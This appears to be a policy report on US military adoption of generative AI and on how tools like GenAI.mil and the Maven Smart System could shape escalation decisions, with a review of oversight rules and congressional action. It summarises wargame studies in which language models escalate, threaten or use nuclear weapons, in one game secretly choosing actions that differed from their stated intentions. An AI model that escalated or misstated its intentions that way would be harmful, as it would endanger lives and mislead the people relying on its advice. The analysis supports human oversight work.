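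Nine months later, two officials gave Vincent very different accounts. One uses AI for "anything I can" and, partly to make the team learn, has told them not to bring in any work that they have not run through AI at least once. The rule will certainly get people to use AI, but some may paste a finished memo into the chatbot and change nothing.

The other official, who pays for Claude at home, estimated that it takes 20 minutes there to do what takes four hours on government systems. The official said this is because GenAI.mil cannot receive work from other software or read an email inbox. Someone who wants help with 30 emails has to copy each one into the portal and copy the answers back, which can take longer than writing the replies.

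This official also said, "I can't build agents." Yet DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) reports that staff had created 100,000 agents on the portal in about two weeks. The official probably wanted software that could act in other programs, while most of these agents are likely chatbots with saved instructions for one task. Many of them also seem to get little use. CDO Magazine reports 870,000 agent sessions by late May, an average of fewer than nine per agent.

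Officials' favourite example of success is using AI to write reports to Congress. Michael said AI could cut the staff time for one from 200 hours to five. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary in the same office, said a short-staffed team had spent about a week using GenAI.mil to write its best report in five years. Neither named the report, and they may have meant the same one. Glassman added that the department would not necessarily have "cold, hard metrics" for the time saved, just as it had none when word processors replaced typewriters.

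### What keeps staff from routine use

Approval takes a long time. According to Defense One, Stanley said that it "could be 18 months" from the department's first call for proposals to permission to run software on its networks. At that pace, a model that was new when the process began may be several versions old when staff first see it. ChatGPT became available sooner. *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026), published by Breaking Defense, reports that the Pentagon announced it for GenAI.mil in February 2026. The Pentagon opened it less than seven months later, after what Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, describes as months of security testing. Stanley's office is trying out AI programs to speed up these reviews.

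Secure computing is scarce, and money alone will not fix that quickly. Mazol told the September conference that the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre (Harper). The department wants data centres that the government owns and contractors run, and smaller units in containers that can go to the front. It has asked for nearly $30 billion for AI supercomputers and computing infrastructure in fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop.

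Staff have had limited access even on ordinary networks. The Army's language-model service, which runs on Ask Sage, was free for 30 days, after which users needed one of a limited number of Army vouchers, according to U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*. WIRED later reported that Army employees received at least 200,000 tokens a month, in an article quoted by Slashdot's *The Army Is Burning Through Its AI Tokens*. That is enough for a model to read about three 100-page reports. The Army gave more tokens to anyone who ran out, and it emailed people who had signed up but were not regularly using the service.

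Training came after access. The department's launch announcement promised free classes, but users said a week later that they had received no formal training. By June, 50,000 people had signed up, about 3 percent of the 1.5 million users Michael claimed, and there was a waiting list. Similarly, the 18th Airborne Corps had been working with MSS for almost six years when the Army announced in March 2026 that it would bring the system into its training and education (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*).

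Rules about data make people cautious, with some reason. In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks over cybersecurity and data governance concerns, so soldiers lost a tool that airmen could still use. When the Air Force closed it, users had three weeks to save their work and no export tool, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. An officer who had spent months building a document library there might hesitate to build another on GenAI.mil. Service members also told DefenseScoop that they did not know who could see their questions, which matters to someone drafting a critical assessment of a superior's plan.

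Habits may be the slowest to change. NATO's task force has met the same resistance from officers who prefer their slides. Stanley said the organisations that did best with AI had changed how they operate instead of automating what they already did. For example, a model might let a staff finish the overnight summary at two in the morning instead of six, but the commander will decide no sooner if the briefing is still at eight.

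### What the counts leave out about planners

Planning staffs have access to AI tools. The combatant commands got it in 2025 through the Army's service, National Law Review reports, and Michael said in June 2026 that all of them had it. But officials count users across the whole workforce, so their figures don't separate planners who compare courses of action from clerks who fill in travel forms.

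Two Army publications deal more directly with planning. *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT* (Pharathikoune, 2025) gives guidance on using the two chatbots in planning and operations. *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (Army Research Laboratory, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Army tested COA-GPT, experimental software that helps soldiers develop courses of action, at Fort Irwin in California. Like the Air Force's trials, both concern what planners could do with AI. To learn what they actually do, someone would have to observe a command's planning cell for several weeks, note which parts of each plan began as a model's draft, and record how long the staff spent checking them.

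### Slow adoption or shallow use

The gap between the 1.7 million people who have tried GenAI.mil and the half a million who use it almost daily could be an ordinary delay in adoption. The portal was nine months old in September, and two of its three models had arrived three weeks earlier. Glassman noted that many of the department's people are mechanics and others who do not work at a desk. If, for illustration, half the workforce does office work, half a million near-daily users would be a third of those office workers. Private employers are not obviously ahead. Fortune (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that 19.5 percent of US companies used AI in May 2026, and 36.1 percent of those with more than 250 employees, though these are shares of companies, not people.

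The large totals may mostly reflect obedience. Hegseth ordered everyone to log in, the Navy made the portal mandatory, and at least one official turns away work that has not been through a chatbot. Two prompts a week is what one would expect from people who try a tool because they were told to. The Air Force also closed NIPRGPT, a chatbot that 700,000 people had used, with three weeks' notice and a replacement that some users considered worse. This suggests it did not believe that urgent work depended on the tool.

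Both readings are probably right about different people. A large minority of the workforce clearly uses GenAI.mil, while most of the others only have access to it. MSS is further along, because staff used it heavily in a war, and some of them probably rely on it. The department could settle much of the argument about GenAI.mil with a figure it presumably already has, the share of people who have tried the portal and now use it almost daily. In September that share was 29 percent. If the problem is delay, the share should rise over the next year, but if people are logging in because of orders, the number of people who have tried it will keep growing and the share will not.

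## How close the tools come to decisions to escalate

How close a tool's output comes to a decision to escalate depends on what kind of output it is, who can check it, and how long they have. The number of users shows how widely a tool has spread, but not whether its output reaches someone who can start or widen a war. One planner in a crisis might affect that decision with a single request, even if half a million people could use a chatbot for emails every day without affecting it.

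A tool's output usually passes through several people before it reaches a decision-maker, but only those who can also see the source material can notice that the model dropped a caveat. The number of people with access to both therefore matters more than the total number who handle the output. They may have months to question the output when it supports a peacetime plan, but only minutes in a crisis.

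A tool's output can be a fact, an option or a recommendation. "Fourteen ships have left the harbour" is a factual claim that someone can check against an image. "Blockade the port" is an option, and "blockade the port rather than bomb it" is a recommendation. A list of options ranked by score is in effect a recommendation. Facts are the easiest to check, but they can put more pressure on a leader than advice does. A president who hears that an enemy is fuelling its missiles may feel that he must act even if nobody recommends it.

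The table applies these measures to several outputs. The numbers of people and the times are estimates based on how staffs usually work.

| Output | Who can check it against the source | Time to check | Kind | Public evidence of real use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A box around a launcher in the Maven Smart System (MSS) | One or more analysts | Seconds to minutes | Fact | Strong |
| A judgment in a CIA assessment | The analyst, perhaps an editor | Hours | Estimate | One AI-generated report of unknown content |
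| An option in a peacetime war plan | A planning team | Weeks or months | Option | Companies' claims and trials |
| An option in a crisis | A few planners | Minutes or hours | Option, often ranked | None |
| A summary that an aide writes for the President | The aide | Minutes | Any of the three | None |

Evidence is scarcest for the outputs closest to a decision to escalate. This could be because nobody uses the tools to produce such outputs, or because that use is secret.

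### The argument that the tools already matter

The case that AI already affects escalation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The tools shape the picture of events and the options that staffs send upward.
2. Leaders choose mostly among the options they receive.
3. Some of the tools' errors and leanings survive review.
4. So the tools influence leaders' choices about escalation.

AI tools could influence a decision to escalate even if the president never used a chatbot, and that influence could favour caution as well as war.

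The tools clearly shape how commanders and staffs see a situation. CSIS reports that the Joint Staff, which prepares the Chairman's advice to the President, uses the Maven Smart System (MSS), as the combatant commands do. There is weaker evidence that the tools shape the options staffs present. The best example, Central Command's link between planning and supply data, is mostly ordinary software. M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory, argues in Military Strategy Magazine that AI differs from earlier military technology because it affects the thinking that produces a strategy, including which alternatives a staff generates. That is plausible, but one of his main examples of adoption, a NATO exercise with 550 MSS users, gives it little support because those users were helping to run the exercise.

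The claim that leaders choose among the options they are given rests on how governments work more than on any measurement. A president can think of a naval blockade himself, but he cannot order one for tomorrow morning unless a staff has worked out which ships to use. He can also reject every option and ask for more. In October 1962, John Kennedy's advisers first discussed air strikes on the Soviet missiles in Cuba and settled on a blockade only after days of argument. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, puts the recorded deliberations of that crisis at 43 hours. Leaders with that much time can develop their own options. The claim is strongest in a fast crisis, because leaders with only an hour will mostly take what the staff brings.

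Whether errors and biases remain after review depends on how models behave in a crisis and how well people resist bad advice, which researchers have tested separately.

### What models do in simulated crises

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran an early and influential test in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), using five models that companies have since replaced. In each run, eight copies of one model each governed an invented country for 14 turns. They chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at the start, and none later de-escalated by a statistically significant amount. In a scenario that began without conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. In that scenario, GPT-3.5 used nuclear weapons in 0.2 percent of its actions, GPT-4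 never used them, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in 7 percent.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) replied that users can control much of this behaviour. Elbaum and Panter reran a simpler version of the game with one small model and added fewer than 50 words to an 1,800-word prompt, telling the model to write down de-escalation strategies before it acted. The average escalation score fell by 57 percent. Reducing the randomness of the model's output cut the score by 48 percent. Some escalation remained, and the score ignores whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. A similarly short addition could presumably increase escalation, and a tired planner in a headquarters might write one.

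An aggressive model might be no more aggressive than the officers it advises, so Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave people and models the same crisis in *Human vs. Machine*. In the scenario, a US carrier group confronts Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and an AI-enabled American weapon then kills some of the Chinese crews by mistake. The people were 214 national-security experts in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models simulated similar teams.

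The models' overall pattern of choices was similar to the experts'. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched them on only 10 and 9. After a cautious first move, 65 percent of human teams became aggressive in the second, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4, a difference within the margin of error, and about 85 percent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

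Two smaller results matter more for planning. The models' choices did not change significantly when the researchers described every simulated player as a strict pacifist, and then as an aggressive sociopath. That is a serious fault in software meant to play a particular enemy commander. GPT-3.5 also fired on Chinese vessels more often when the researchers added the President's priorities, which included avoiding escalation of the crisis.

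Payne used newer models and longer games. In each of 21 games, two models (or two copies of one) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
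| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it faced a copy of itself, so 7 percent is a single case. Gemini chose that war deliberately. GPT-5.2's two cases came from an "accident" rule that sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one, although GPT-5.2 had already chosen severe nuclear actions. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

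GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

The language a model reasons in can affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a separate test with an English prompt, telling the model to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launch recommendations from 93 percent to 37 percent. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

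### From a simulation to a headquarters

The rates in these experiments poorly predict what a model would do in a headquarters. In most of the experiments, the model plays the leader, while a staff officer is more likely to ask it to summarise reports or draft a paragraph that other people will rewrite. The games also reward winning and cause no real deaths. Touchent's prompt made launching the best move and did not mention civilians. She presented the scenario as a board game partly because some models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

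Fixed menus of actions leave out much of what diplomats do, such as consulting an ally or waiting for a better satellite image. The models tested also differ from a command's system, which has its own instructions, documents and software tools and may run a version that refuses fewer requests. Rivera and colleagues describe their results as an illustrative proof of concept.

Sensitivity to wording is more likely to carry over to real planning, because it appeared in different games with different models. Adding a line about priorities, setting a deadline or switching the language changed the answers, sometimes in a direction few users would have guessed. A planner writing a prompt chooses such details without knowing their effect.

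### Whether people catch bad advice

A model's tendencies matter less if the people who review its work correct them. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily people change their minds on advice from AI. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile in ten seconds or less. Participants then received a randomly right or wrong suggestion, attributed to a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer.

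People with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of switching after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 percent among those who knew a little and fell to 16 percent among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make officers more trusting of AI before further training makes them more careful.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) suggests that military staff do this task differently from the public, although Horowitz and Kahn had earlier seen no reason to expect a difference. The researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age. On the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9 percent. Both groups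 rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time.

The cadets' percentages seem to cover every easy round with AI advice, including those in which the advice was correct or already agreed with the cadet. They are based on 516 trials, close to the 519 expected from 236 cadets playing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in 44 percent of all rounds. A cadet who was already right and kept her answer when the advice agreed with it would count as having rejected correct advice, so the 45 percent probably overstates distrust. For a similar reason, the 3.9 percent understates how often people follow wrong advice. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model puts the chance of following it at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

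The comparison still favours the cadets, though training may not be the whole explanation. They did much better than the public in the practice rounds, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. They were also volunteers at the start of their careers, so their results may not apply to colonels in a crisis.

Rejecting a system's correct output can be just as dangerous. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

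In both experiments, a careful person could often catch bad advice by looking at the aircraft's wings and tail. A planner can't inspect an option that a model left out, so omissions probably go unnoticed more often. The 8 percent is therefore more relevant to checking a target than to checking a plan.

AI tools probably have some influence on escalation, especially in a fast-moving crisis, but it is unclear how large that influence is or whether it favours restraint.

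### More control, less judgment or little difference

One view is that better and faster information gives leaders more control. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II asked his army to turn east against Russia and leave France alone. His chief of staff said this was impossible because the only current plan sent most of the army west, and nobody could improvise new railway timetables for a million men. A staff that could have redrawn those timetables overnight would have given the Kaiser a choice. On this view, leaders blunder into large wars partly because more limited options aren't ready, and software that prepares those options sooner makes restraint more practical.

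Faster planning does not guarantee that a commander gets more time to think. If a staff finishes a plan in one hour instead of ten, the commander can spend the other nine hours considering it or attack nine hours earlier. An adversary who expects an early attack also has a reason to hurry.

Critics reply that having to review many options quickly leaves less room for human judgment, even if nobody trusts the machine blindly, since a staff cannot properly check a dozen drafted options in 30 minutes. Elbaum and Panter, who expect the military to adopt these tools and want it to use them well, acknowledge that leaders in a crisis sometimes need to slow events down so that tempers can cool. Rivera and colleagues warn that people could come to follow a model's advice with so little thought that they effectively hand it the decision.

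A third group of sceptics thinks everyone in the dispute overestimates software's influence. A leader may go to war because he believes the other side will never keep an agreement, because he promised an ally, or because he has long wanted to, and a better summary will not change these reasons. This would also explain why governments with excellent intelligence still start wars that go badly.

The sceptics are probably right that AI tools have little influence on most decisions to begin a war. No public evidence links an AI tool to President Trump's choice to attack Iran, and he had plenty of political reasons to consider. But later decisions, such as whether to hit one target or 1,000 and what to do once the enemy responds, depend much more on what a staff can prepare by the next morning. On these decisions, the critics have somewhat better evidence than the optimists. Commanders in the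 Iran war reportedly disregarded warnings about old intelligence in their hurry, though AI's role is uncertain. No comparable public case shows a staff using the time AI saved to find a more restrained option.

### Nuclear command

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. After detection and briefing, a president might have ten minutes or less to decide whether to respond, and very few people could question a warning in that time. Judged by the time left and the number of people who could question its output, software that helps detect an attack would come closer to a catastrophic decision than any planning assistant, even though it only reports whether an attack seems to be under way.

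The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now made some such commitment, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

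Congress has also acted, though cautiously. In 2023, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to require human oversight of nuclear launches. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 instead made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires positive human action.

The 2022 commitment extends to the information a president receives, while the statement with Xi covers only the decision. A model could rank nuclear options for a president without violating that statement, as long as the president made the choice. None of the commitments specifies how much time a human must have to decide or what they must be able to check.

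Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, wants to use AI in the work that precedes a decision. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making in a modernised nuclear command system but must never make the decisions itself. He did not say which tools the command uses in nuclear planning.

Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and Scale AI, tested how models answer questions of this kind. They gave eight models many variations of 151 scenarios and asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, no model chose to use nuclear weapons in 2 percent or more of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers that chose either nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

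The same model often changed its answer when the researchers repeated a question with the choices in a different order. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options, so a user who asked only once would not have known that the advice was unstable. Gemini was the most consistent model but also chose nuclear use most often.

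Averaged across the models, nuclear options also made up a larger share of answers on behalf of North Korea (31 percent) than on behalf of the United States (10 percent). Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. The researchers have no answers from human experts to compare with the models' answers, and they do not support using language models to make nuclear decisions.

### Three strike options in an hour

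Suppose a missile hits a US destroyer off a hostile country's coast at 2 p.m. and kills eleven sailors. The regional commander wants strike options before the Secretary of Defense calls at 3 p.m. A planner gives a language model the intelligence reports, a list of available forces and the commander's request. Two minutes later, the model has drafted three options: destroy the launcher that fired, every missile battery on the coast, or the batteries and the hostile country's naval headquarters in its capital. It recommends the second option, destroying every coastal battery.

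By all three measures, this output is very close to a decision. The operations chief, a lawyer and the commander will read it, but only the planner has seen both the draft and the reports behind it. They have 58 minutes. The commander asked for options but is getting a recommendation, which looks moderate because it is placed between a smaller and a larger strike.

In that time, the staff can confirm where the launcher is, who lives nearby and whether the available missiles can reach it. Missing options are harder to notice. All three options are strikes on the mainland, and none involves waiting to find out whether the government ordered the attack or a local crew acted alone.

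The model produced three strike options because the commander asked for strikes, and a human staff would probably have done the same. But people who have to write the options themselves usually argue about which ones are worth writing, and during that argument somebody might ask why the United States has to strike tonight. That argument is easier to skip when the model has already drafted three options.

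The prompt needs checking as well as the answer. A staff's one-hour deadline differs from the deadlines in Payne's games, when the side that was behind was defeated. But if the planner adds that the batteries will move at dusk and the opportunity will be lost, the prompt becomes much more like those games. He can delete that sentence and run the request again. Five runs would take ten minutes, and if the headquarters in the capital appears in only two of them, the staff will know that its place on the list was partly due to chance. Meanwhile, a second planner who has not seen the draft can write her own list, including at least one option without a strike.

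Without the model, the staff might have spent 50 minutes adapting an old plan and had ten left to check it. With the model, they have most of the hour for checking, so the decision could be better examined. But the commander might read the draft at 2:10, decide on the second option, and call the Secretary before the staff has finished checking it.

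## What the public and Congress can check

Outsiders have few ways to check whether staffs already use language models to write options in a crisis. Most of their sources give better evidence that a tool exists than of how people use it.

| Source | Example | What it reveals about use | Where it stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget papers | The request for more than $1.5 billion to widen access to the Maven Smart System (MSS) | Which uses the department wants to pay for | Plans, not results |
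| Contract notices | Scale AI's $500 million ceiling | Almost nothing | Supplier and spending limit |
| Official speeches | The half a million near-daily users of GenAI.mil | How many people use a tool, sometimes an example | The speaker chooses the example and rarely defines "user" |
| Press leaks | Claude in the Venezuela raid | A particular operation or task | Readers cannot judge the source |
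| Court filings | Stanley's count of tokens on the top secret version of MSS | A specific figure for one network | Only what helps one side's case |
| Freedom-of-information releases | OpenAI's contract for classified networks | What each side agreed to do | Blacked-out pages, and nothing on what happened later |
| Audits | Central Command planners checking supplies as they plan | How a task changed | Slow, and often without the system's name |

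Auditors see the work most closely because they can interview the staff who do it, but they are much slower than reporters with anonymous sources. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) took more than two years to review the plan to link command systems, and several generations of language models came out in that time.

Weak sources can also support each other. An anonymous source said that MSS had a top secret version. That claim was weak evidence on its own, but Stanley later gave a court the number of tokens that version's users process.

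### Gaps in the disclosure rules

The White House budget office requires civilian departments to publish AI inventories like the State Department's, but its rules largely exempt national-security systems, a legal category that includes computers used for intelligence work and for commanding forces. MSS almost certainly falls into that category.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a separate policy for AI in such systems in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The policy must include "reporting requirements" and follow the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate", but the memorandum does not require a public inventory. Officials had until 3 September to issue the policy, and it is unclear whether they did. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

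Another gap comes from the Pentagon's use of *other transaction agreements* to buy software. These let the department pay for a prototype outside most of the usual procurement rules. They suit young companies that would refuse an ordinary defence contract, but they leave less information on the public record. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight expects the department to rely more on such agreements. It took 14 months and a lawsuit for the public to see any of the terms of the four AI prototype contracts of July 2025.

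### Following ChatGPT onto the secret network

Several kinds of source mention OpenAI's model, so it is a good test of how much an outsider can learn. Official announcements and the released papers show that the company has a contract for classified networks and may send engineers to combatant commands. Under Secretary Emil Michael's remarks about what MSS users think of ChatGPT place it at the "used" stage.

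No source shows which commands use ChatGPT on classified networks, how many planners do, how often they find mistakes, or whether any of its output has gone into a war plan. Besides the contract's oversight section, officials blacked out the descriptions of products added in later versions, citing both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, according to The Intercept. Protecting a company's product plans from competitors is a much weaker reason for secrecy than protecting troops, and readers may not know which reason applied to a given redaction.

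The Pentagon probably knows more than the public and Congress do. Holland & Knight expects the Pentagon to ask contractors for better logs and for ways to trace decisions made with AI.

### Rules for weapons and rules for planning software

The Pentagon's best-known AI rule, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, so it does not cover most planning and analysis tools. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces use it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need.

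The line between a weapon and a planning tool is sometimes unclear, as when MSS sends a target directly to the software that controls a rocket launcher. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. But a language model that drafts three courses of action for a commander is clearly a planning tool, and no public rule requires a comparable review before a staff uses such a model.

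Commanders remain responsible under the law of war for the attacks they order, no matter who or what drafted the plan. NSPM-11 requires all AI in national-security work to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for using it lawfully. These general duties don't specify how many times a planner should run a prompt or whether the planner must disclose that a model wrote one of the options.

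NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09. No new version seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is still the public one.

### What is left of the earlier safeguards

NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" President Biden's 2024 national-security memorandum on AI, along with "associated guidance". That guidance had listed specific risks that agencies should reduce, such as unlawful discrimination.

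Observers disagree about how much this changes in practice. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw autonomous-weapons policy at the Pentagon under Biden, finds "more continuity than change" in the new memorandum, because it also makes people in the chain of command accountable. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Nguyen, he doubts whether others will trust this White House to carry it out. The privacy group EPIC is harsher, saying in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. Horowitz is probably right that the principles have changed little, but a list of named risks gives an inspector more to check than a general duty to be accountable.

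The status of the Pentagon's own ethical principles is less certain. Adopted in 2020, they call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The January 2026 strategy neither mentions nor rescinds them. Defense One reports that the strategy also leaves the older preference for meaningful human control formally in place while ordering "any lawful use" terms in contracts, which could lead commanders to read the rules differently. According to the strategy, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

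### What Congress has required

Congress mostly makes rules for military AI through the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual law on defence policy. The act for fiscal 2026 contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, which *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) analyses in detail.

Section 1533 is the most important provision for planning tools. It requires a Pentagon team to write a standard method for assessing AI models, covering performance, testing, security and "compliance with ethical principles". This gives the principles some support in law, even if the strategy omits them. The team has until June 2027 to finish the method and until January 2028 to assess the department's major systems. A model that staff used in the opening weeks of the Iran war might not get its first required assessment until almost two years later. The January strategy calls for new models to be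 in use within 30 days of their public release.

The law also defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. The definition would include a chatbot that thousands of clerks use for travel forms but could exclude a planning assistant for 40 officers at one command.

Other sections of the act give Congress information or set up new bodies:

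- Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09, and why.
- Section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to prepare for much more advanced AI. It owes Congress a report by 31 January 2027, but by the end of June no public document showed that it existed.
- Sections 6602 and 6603 tell the intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs and to set testing standards. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* calls this framework "threadbare" beside the 2024 guidance.

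The bills for fiscal 2027 deal more directly with decision support. The House committee's text would extend Pentagon policy to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on the use of force, including operational planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called that a "big change." He argued that a human planning group has built-in checks because its members have different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its answer. William Bender, a retired general who was the Air Force's chief information officer, also wants oversight, but warned that if Congress is slow to loosen controls, they could needlessly hold the tools back.

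The Senate committee's version is more detailed and concentrates on autonomous weapons and the use of force. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a central store of reports on failures and near misses. It would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But it leaves out a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, so AI could still help choose the targets.

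These were committee drafts, and Basumallik and colleagues cautioned in July that any final provision on autonomous weapons might look quite different. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the final bill. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers still had differences to settle.

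### Senator Warren's ten questions

Members of Congress may know far more than the public because they can receive classified briefings, but at least one senator says they do not. On 6 July 2026 Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that his department had given neither Congress nor the public meaningful details of how it planned to use AI or what testing it had done. She also complained that the Pentagon's announcement of the eight classified-network agreements cited only the amount of use as evidence of success.

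Warren (2026) asked the Pentagon ten questions and wanted answers by 20 July, unclassified as far as practicable. She requested the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. She asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model. She also asked whether AI helps to select targets at any stage and, if so, how the department checks the results. Last, she asked how the department compares the accuracy of different companies' models for a particular use. Warren also urged seven of the companies to publish their contracts, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026).

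No reply from the Pentagon is publicly known. A full reply might still have left out the uses most closely tied to escalation, because none of the ten questions mentions courses of action, campaign plans or intelligence assessments. In February, advocacy groups had made a broader request, asking Congress to require regular Pentagon reports on AI in classified systems, according to Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026).

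### Who tests the tools

The Pentagon's independent testing office, run by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, judges whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that cut nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

A year later, GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds that the staff lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more fast-track programmes. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the office had 15 of roughly 110 such programmes on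 its oversight list. The office also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected its testing.

The Senate draft would nevertheless make this office responsible for checking that AI systems work against an enemy who adapts. Liang reports that the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. NSPM-11 sets out other ways to test AI inside the national-security agencies, including a special test range. These tests could be technically better, but an agency that wants to use a model has a reason to pass it. Without independent results, outsiders are left with figures like the 36 percent time saving that Scale AI advertises.

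### How much has to stay secret

An enemy could exploit what the Pentagon publishes about its AI tools. If the department disclosed that a vision model often misses launchers under white netting in snow, the enemy would hide launchers that way. An enemy who knew that a planning tool nearly always recommends hitting air defences first could move them and leave decoys. Details that are harmless on their own can also be revealing together. For example, a sudden rise in planners' accounts at one command might show that it was preparing for something. The Pentagon has long been cautious about such disclosures. In 2023 a spokesperson declined to discuss how Directive 3000.09 applied to any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

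These arguments don't justify withholding everything. A yearly department-wide count of users by job type would separate planners from clerks without identifying any operation. Test methods are also fairly safe to publish, because they don't reveal where the software failed. NSPM-11 directs agencies to submit standard methods for review before publication "where appropriate". The Air Force has released error rates for experimental planning tools.

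Error rates are the hardest results to disclose. Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time overall but only 60 percent of the time in snow. Publishing the overall figure is safe but could mislead people about how well the model works in snow, and publishing the snow figure would help an enemy. The detailed figures therefore have to go to people with clearances who do not depend on the programme's success, such as congressional staff and independent testers.

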